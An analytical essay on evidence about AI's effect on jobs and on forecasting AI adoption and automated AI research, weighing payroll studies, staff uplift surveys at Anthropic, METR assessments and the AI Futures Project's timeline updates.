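Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature. This seems too strict if "harm" means only that young people in these occupations have fallen behind, which the payroll data show fairly clearly. But the paper is right that the evidence is inconclusive about whether AI is the cause.

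The Danish finding for early-career jobs doesn't settle the disagreement. The comparison of individual workers follows people who already have jobs, so it misses graduates who were never hired. The comparison of workplaces could detect a fall in hiring through total hours, but the two years it covers ended 18 months before the latest US data.

### Junior jobs at firms that hire for AI

A third source of data is online career profiles and job adverts. In the May 2026 version of *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They count a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build the technology into its business. After early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mostly because they hired fewer juniors.

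This method doesn't depend on workers or executives describing their AI use, and the job titles in profiles make it possible to separate juniors from seniors. But most firms that use AI never advertise for an integrator. If 40 percent of the firms in such a study use AI and only 4 percent post one of these adverts, then 36 of every 96 remaining firms, or 37.5 percent, also use AI. By the formula above, the estimated gap between users and non-users would be at most 62.5 percent of the true gap.

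The comparison could also overstate AI's effect on junior hiring. Firms that advertise for AI integrators are probably unusual, and many may be technology companies that hired too many juniors during the pandemic and then stopped. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, which is very early for it to have changed hiring across thousands of firms. People new to the labour market may also take time to add their first job to their online profiles, but this would distort the comparison only if the delay differed between the two groups of firms.

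The payroll and profile studies both find that employers have hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing them. Payroll records don't rely on anyone updating a profile, and job adverts don't rely on exposure scores, so this agreement is good evidence that junior hiring fell. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, because anything else that discouraged white-collar firms from hiring after 2022 would appear in both. Lodefalk (2026) examines another possible cause, monetary policy, starting from a popular chart in which US share prices rise by more than 70 percent after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30 percent. Interest rates rose sharply in the same period, though many people blamed AI for the difference.

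### Executives expect cuts and workers expect growth

Executives and employees have different expectations about how AI will affect jobs. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives in their four-country survey expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. In a company with 1,000 staff, the executives' forecast would mean seven fewer jobs and the employees' forecast five more.

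The executives' forecasts for output, employment and productivity are consistent on average, though they could still be wrong. They expect AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, which would raise output per person by about 1.5 percent, close to the 1.4 percent productivity gain they expect. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their answers are probably a better guide to company plans than employees' answers. Employees may have less information, or they may not want to imagine losing their jobs. But executives may feel that investors want to hear about savings.

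Averages like these also hide differences between firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that large companies expect AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller firms expect modest growth. A survey that counts every firm equally would therefore give a more optimistic forecast than one that weights firms by employment. The executives also expect a shift from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones, which could affect many people even if total employment stays the same.

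Firms' stated intentions for AI have been a poor guide to what later happened to labour. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. TechInformed reports that in industries where firms had wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly, although those industries used more capital. AI was far less capable then, so firms that now plan to automate may be more likely to succeed.

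## Can forecasts be built on these data?

Forecasts of how many firms will use AI over the next few years look feasible, because surveys and payment records show different levels of adoption but fairly similar growth. Forecasts of AI progress are less reliable. One prominent method extrapolates from what staff at a single AI company say about their own productivity, and plausible corrections to those answers move its forecast date by more than two years.

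### When will half of US firms use AI?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people use the technology, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again as the last holdouts join. The standard version is the logistic curve:

share using AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀)))

where t is time in years, t₅₀ is when the share reaches 50 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. On this curve the odds of using AI, meaning users divided by non-users, grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 at the halfway point, so

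years until 50 percent = −ln(odds now) / ln(yearly growth factor of the odds)

Under the old wording of the Census Bureau's business survey (BTOS), AI use rose from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent of firms in the year to September 2025. The odds of a firm using AI rose from 0.060 to 0.106, a factor of 1.76. If the odds kept growing by that factor each year, half of firms would use AI in about 4 years.

The Bureau then broadened its question, and the rate at the end of 2025 was 18 percent. If adoption continued from there at the same pace, half of firms would use AI in 2.7 years. A forecaster who overlooked the new wording would see a rise from 5.7 to 18 percent in 15 months and expect adoption to reach 50 percent in 1.5 years.

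| Starting point | Yearly growth of the odds | Time to 50 percent | Forecast for early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6%, old wording (September 2025) | 1.76x | 4.0 years | 16% (question no longer asked) |
| 18%, new wording (December 2025) | 1.76x | 2.7 years | 26% |
| 18%, with the new wording mistaken for growth | 2.81x | 1.5 years | 33% |

The survey's actual rate in early October 2026 was 24.6 percent. The second forecast, which uses the pace from the old question and the level from the new one, was off by about one percentage point. The third forecast failed, even though predicting ten months ahead is an easy test.

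Other sources show similar growth. Under the new wording, the odds in BTOS grew by a factor of 1.65 a year. They grew by a factor of 1.68 among Ramp's customers, and by 1.55 among workers in the Real-Time Population Survey in the year to November 2025. Ramp's adoption rate rose more than the Census rate in percentage points but less in percentage terms because the two were at different places on similar curves. Ramp's customers passed 50 percent in early 2026, whereas US firms in general would reach it around the end of 2028 at their recent pace. A forecaster can therefore get a reasonable growth rate from a source whose adoption level is far too high, but can't use that source to date when firms in general will reach a given level.

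### How the curve can mislead

Two points on the early part of a logistic curve can't show where it will level off. The calculations above assume that every firm will eventually use AI, but curves that level off at 60 or 45 percent also fit the data so far. If adoption levels off at 60 percent, it would reach 50 percent about 3.2 years after October 2026 instead of 2.2, based on the new BTOS figures. If it levels off at 45 percent, it would never reach 50 percent.

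A forecast also depends on the period it is fitted to. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the old BTOS series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. A logistic curve would steepen at this stage anyway, but by much less. One fitted to the slower period would have put the halfway mark more than a decade away. Poleg calls the break exploratory because the method searched for the date that fitted best.

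Changing attitudes could produce part of the growth in reported use. In the invented workforce from the section on whether people report their AI use accurately, reported use rose from 25 to 47 percent as managers went from forbidding AI to wanting it, although nobody new had started using it. Over three years, that would look like the odds of use growing 1.39x a year. Ramp's payment records are a useful check because they don't depend on attitudes.

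Firms' own plans predicted AI use well in the one case where later results are available. At the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms in the Census survey used AI, and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months. Linear interpolation between the November 2025 and October 2026 readings puts AI use at 22 percent in June 2026, almost exactly six months later.

Many firms' answers could still have been wrong despite that match, because firms that planned to start and didn't may have been offset by firms that started without planning to. The Bureau questions the same firms every 12 weeks, so it could check by comparing each firm's plan with its later answers. Plans for the next six months are also easier to keep than plans for several years.

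### From staff surveys to a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

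The group originally based these forecasts on METR's "time horizons", which measure AI by the length of the coding tasks it can complete. But nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. They prefer uplift because its target is clearer.

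The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the *gain* from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is zero. The time left is

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

where 20x is roughly the uplift at which the group thinks AI could replace human coders. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The target matters less than it may seem. The group's full model puts it at 32x, which would add only about three and a half months.

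The inputs include surveys of staff at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, in April 2026. The gain over 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months.

The AI Futures Project adjusted these answers before using them. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. His estimate of current uplift, 2x, is half of what staff reported. He took a rough lower bound of 1.04x from METR's later trial of programmers, and also considered a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

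A problem that is harder to correct is that the 1.25x was the median answer from a group selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x was a geometric mean. If five people report 1.1x, 1.2x, 1.25x, 2x and 8x, the median is 1.25x but the geometric mean is 1.9x. Part of the reported growth could come from switching from a median to a geometric mean, or from asking different people.

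The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed its views, although it tried not to look at the results first. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as how much computing power a company reserves for customers instead of research.

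### Does a steady bias cancel out?

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this hardly affects the estimated doubling time unless the bias has grown a lot. Whether that is right depends on what people exaggerate.

Suppose respondents always report twice the true gain. The true uplift then went from 1.125x to 2.5x, and the gain still rose twelvefold, from 0.125 to 1.5, so the estimated doubling time is correct. The reported gain is too high by one doubling, which makes the forecast only two months too early.

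Suppose instead that respondents multiply uplift itself by 1.2. The true uplift then rose from 1.04x to 3.33x, and the true gain grew 56-fold rather than the reported twelvefold, doubling every 1.2 months. A constant exaggeration of this kind makes growth look slower than it was, because it hides how small the gain was at the start.

With a slightly larger error, the method fails. Programmers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was 1.25x, but their time records implied 0.84x. Anthropic's staff also reported 1.25x in September 2025. If they made the same mistake, AI was slowing them down at that point, so there was no gain to double.

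The bias may also have changed between the surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that Mythos Preview's true uplift was about 1.55x for technical staff's work as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He described these figures as imprecise guesses. The rows below illustrate the simple formula under different assumptions and are not the project's forecasts.

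| True uplift, September 2025 | True uplift, April 2026 | Gain doubles every | Time from April 2026 to 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months | 5 months |
| 1.25x | 1.75x | 4.4 months | 21 months |
| 1.25x | 1.55x | 6.2 months | 31 months |
| 1.1x | 1.55x | 2.8 months | 15 months |

Replacing the latest survey answer of 4x with 1.55x makes the forecast date for automated coding 26 months later. But lowering the first answer as well, from 1.25x to 1.1x, brings the date forward again by more than a year. Someone who distrusts the surveys can't conclude from that alone that automated coding is further off, because the effect depends on which answers they discount.

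The first row has already proved wrong, at least as a forecast of what staff would say. It implies 20x by September 2026 and 37x by early November, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) reports that Anthropic staff were informally giving figures of about 12x in November. If the April and November answers are comparable, the reported gain doubled every 3.7 months, close to the project's corrected estimate of 3.5 months. The correction therefore looks sensible, but these reports don't show whether the true uplift was 12x.

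### Why ask the staff at all?

Anthropic used an earlier survey of its own to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this because of its small sample (16 people), its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Participants' estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

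Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that asking employees, managers and leaders is one of the best ways to measure uplift inside AI companies. Outsiders can't run trials with a model they don't have, and extrapolating from older models is risky when a new one is much better. Even public models are hard to test once programmers refuse to work without them, as METR found. Greenblatt also said that if he came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

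His main objection was to the question. Anthropic hadn't made clear what "productivity uplift" meant, and he distinguishes several meanings:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything they do, to be as productive without AI (serial labour acceleration)
- how many times more employees the company would need without AI (parallel labour acceleration)
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
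- what share of the work AI does.

Having ten times as many employees is worth much less than having employees who each work ten times as fast, because people have to coordinate and some steps can't be done at the same time. Last week's work may also include tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

People asked how much AI speeds up their work may also answer for the tasks where it helps most. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59 percent of Anthropic's staff said a task that suits AI well takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. Someone who is four times as fast on half of her work and no faster on the rest has an overall uplift of only 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's estimate. If she answered "4x" for the tasks where AI helps, a forecaster who applied that figure to her whole job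 would overestimate her uplift.

In the same survey, 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The staff may be right, since they see new models first. But people who expect rapid progress may also notice it more readily in their own work.

Greenblatt suggests that companies publish the exact question, how long people spent answering, and how much their leadership believes the result. Better still, an outside organisation could run the same survey at several companies. He would rather survey employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and care about forecasting than a random sample. That should make the answers clearer, but it would select for people who already hold views on how soon AI will transform research. Companies could reduce this problem by also surveying a random sample, and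 by asking the same people the same questions after each new model so that changes in the group aren't mistaken for growth. METR recommends larger samples and finer answer options.

### What eight times as much code implies

Company records offer a way to estimate uplift without asking anyone. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what this might mean for research. Kwa starts from a standard economic model in which research needs both code and other work, such as planning experiments:

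researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8x.

The result depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers with fast coding tools soon run short of other work and shift their time to it. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and the time saved gives an uplift of 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a 4.2-fold increase in coding speed is enough and the uplift is 3.1x. The two estimates are close partly by luck, because the effect of substitution nearly disappears when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold increase used here.

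The quality of the extra code is a bigger uncertainty. AI may need more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the increase at Anthropic from eightfold to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that is barely useful, or write more because coding with AI is fun.

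Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5x. His colleague Nate Rush finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5-fold, which Kwa's formula would convert to an uplift of 1.6x. AI might also speed up work other than coding, and a 1.3-fold speedup there would raise an estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x.

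Other records suggest that it does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that the company was also closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so more agent output won't necessarily mean more useful work.

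The code records are probably a better guide to how fast uplift grew than to how large it is. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. Kwa's simple formula converts these figures to uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x, so the gain doubled every 3.6 months on average. This supports the rapid growth in the staff surveys but suggests a lower level of uplift. Most of the growth came between late 2025 and early 2026, and these figures would overstate it if AI code became wordier or less useful over the period.

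### Why the November 2026 forecasts moved

In November the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of evidence about the pace of AI progress rather than staff self-reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on employee surveys and internal data about Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing. Its main estimate, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

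Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of this by November at less than 4 percent. All of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

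Self-reports played a smaller part this time, and relying on them gave later dates. Extrapolating staff's reported uplift gave mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, later than the other simple methods. Another method gave December 2027 if the self-reports were accurate, but July 2027 if AI had contributed almost nothing a year earlier. As in the last row of the table above, a lower starting point means faster growth and an earlier date.

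The new evidence has its own weaknesses. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4x when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.4x acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3x, well below the 1.7x used in the new forecasts. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

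Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, points out that doubling the overall pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and for training larger models. She estimates that productivity would have to be multiplied by 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps by 10 now because each new improvement is harder to find. The latter figure is close to the 12x that staff informally report.

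The match is encouraging but weak, because the required uplift depends heavily on the assumptions. Greenblatt's version of the calculation assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. Under that assumption, doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of 5.3x, and the 1.7x acceleration in the November forecasts requires about 3.7x. Anthropic's earlier statement implied that a doubling requires about 40x. Any survey answer from 4x to 40x could therefore be taken as confirmation that AI had doubled the pace.

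The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of about this size. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

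### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

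In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His statement differs from the October report's, but both could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn, or if AI helped the lab release models faster without making its index rise faster. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rested on a measured trend.

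Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's accounts of themselves may both be right. The companies have different models, and AI could have sped up research at one before the other. They also use different internal indices, so part of the difference in their results may come from the measurements. Either way, the share of code that AI writes is a poor predictor of the pace of progress, since it was high at both companies. Forecasting from Anthropic's figures alone also means assuming that the leading company's experience will continue, and it gives little indication of when others will follow.

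A common measure would help separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how they divide their computing power. The company also plans to let independent evaluators check such figures from inside. Google DeepMind's 88 percent is a similar figure, but the two companies would have to agree on what counts as human help before anyone could compare their figures. The same outside judges could classify a sample of tasks at both companies, and do so again after each major release. This would show whether AI's share of the work was growing, without anyone having to guess how long the work would have taken by hand.
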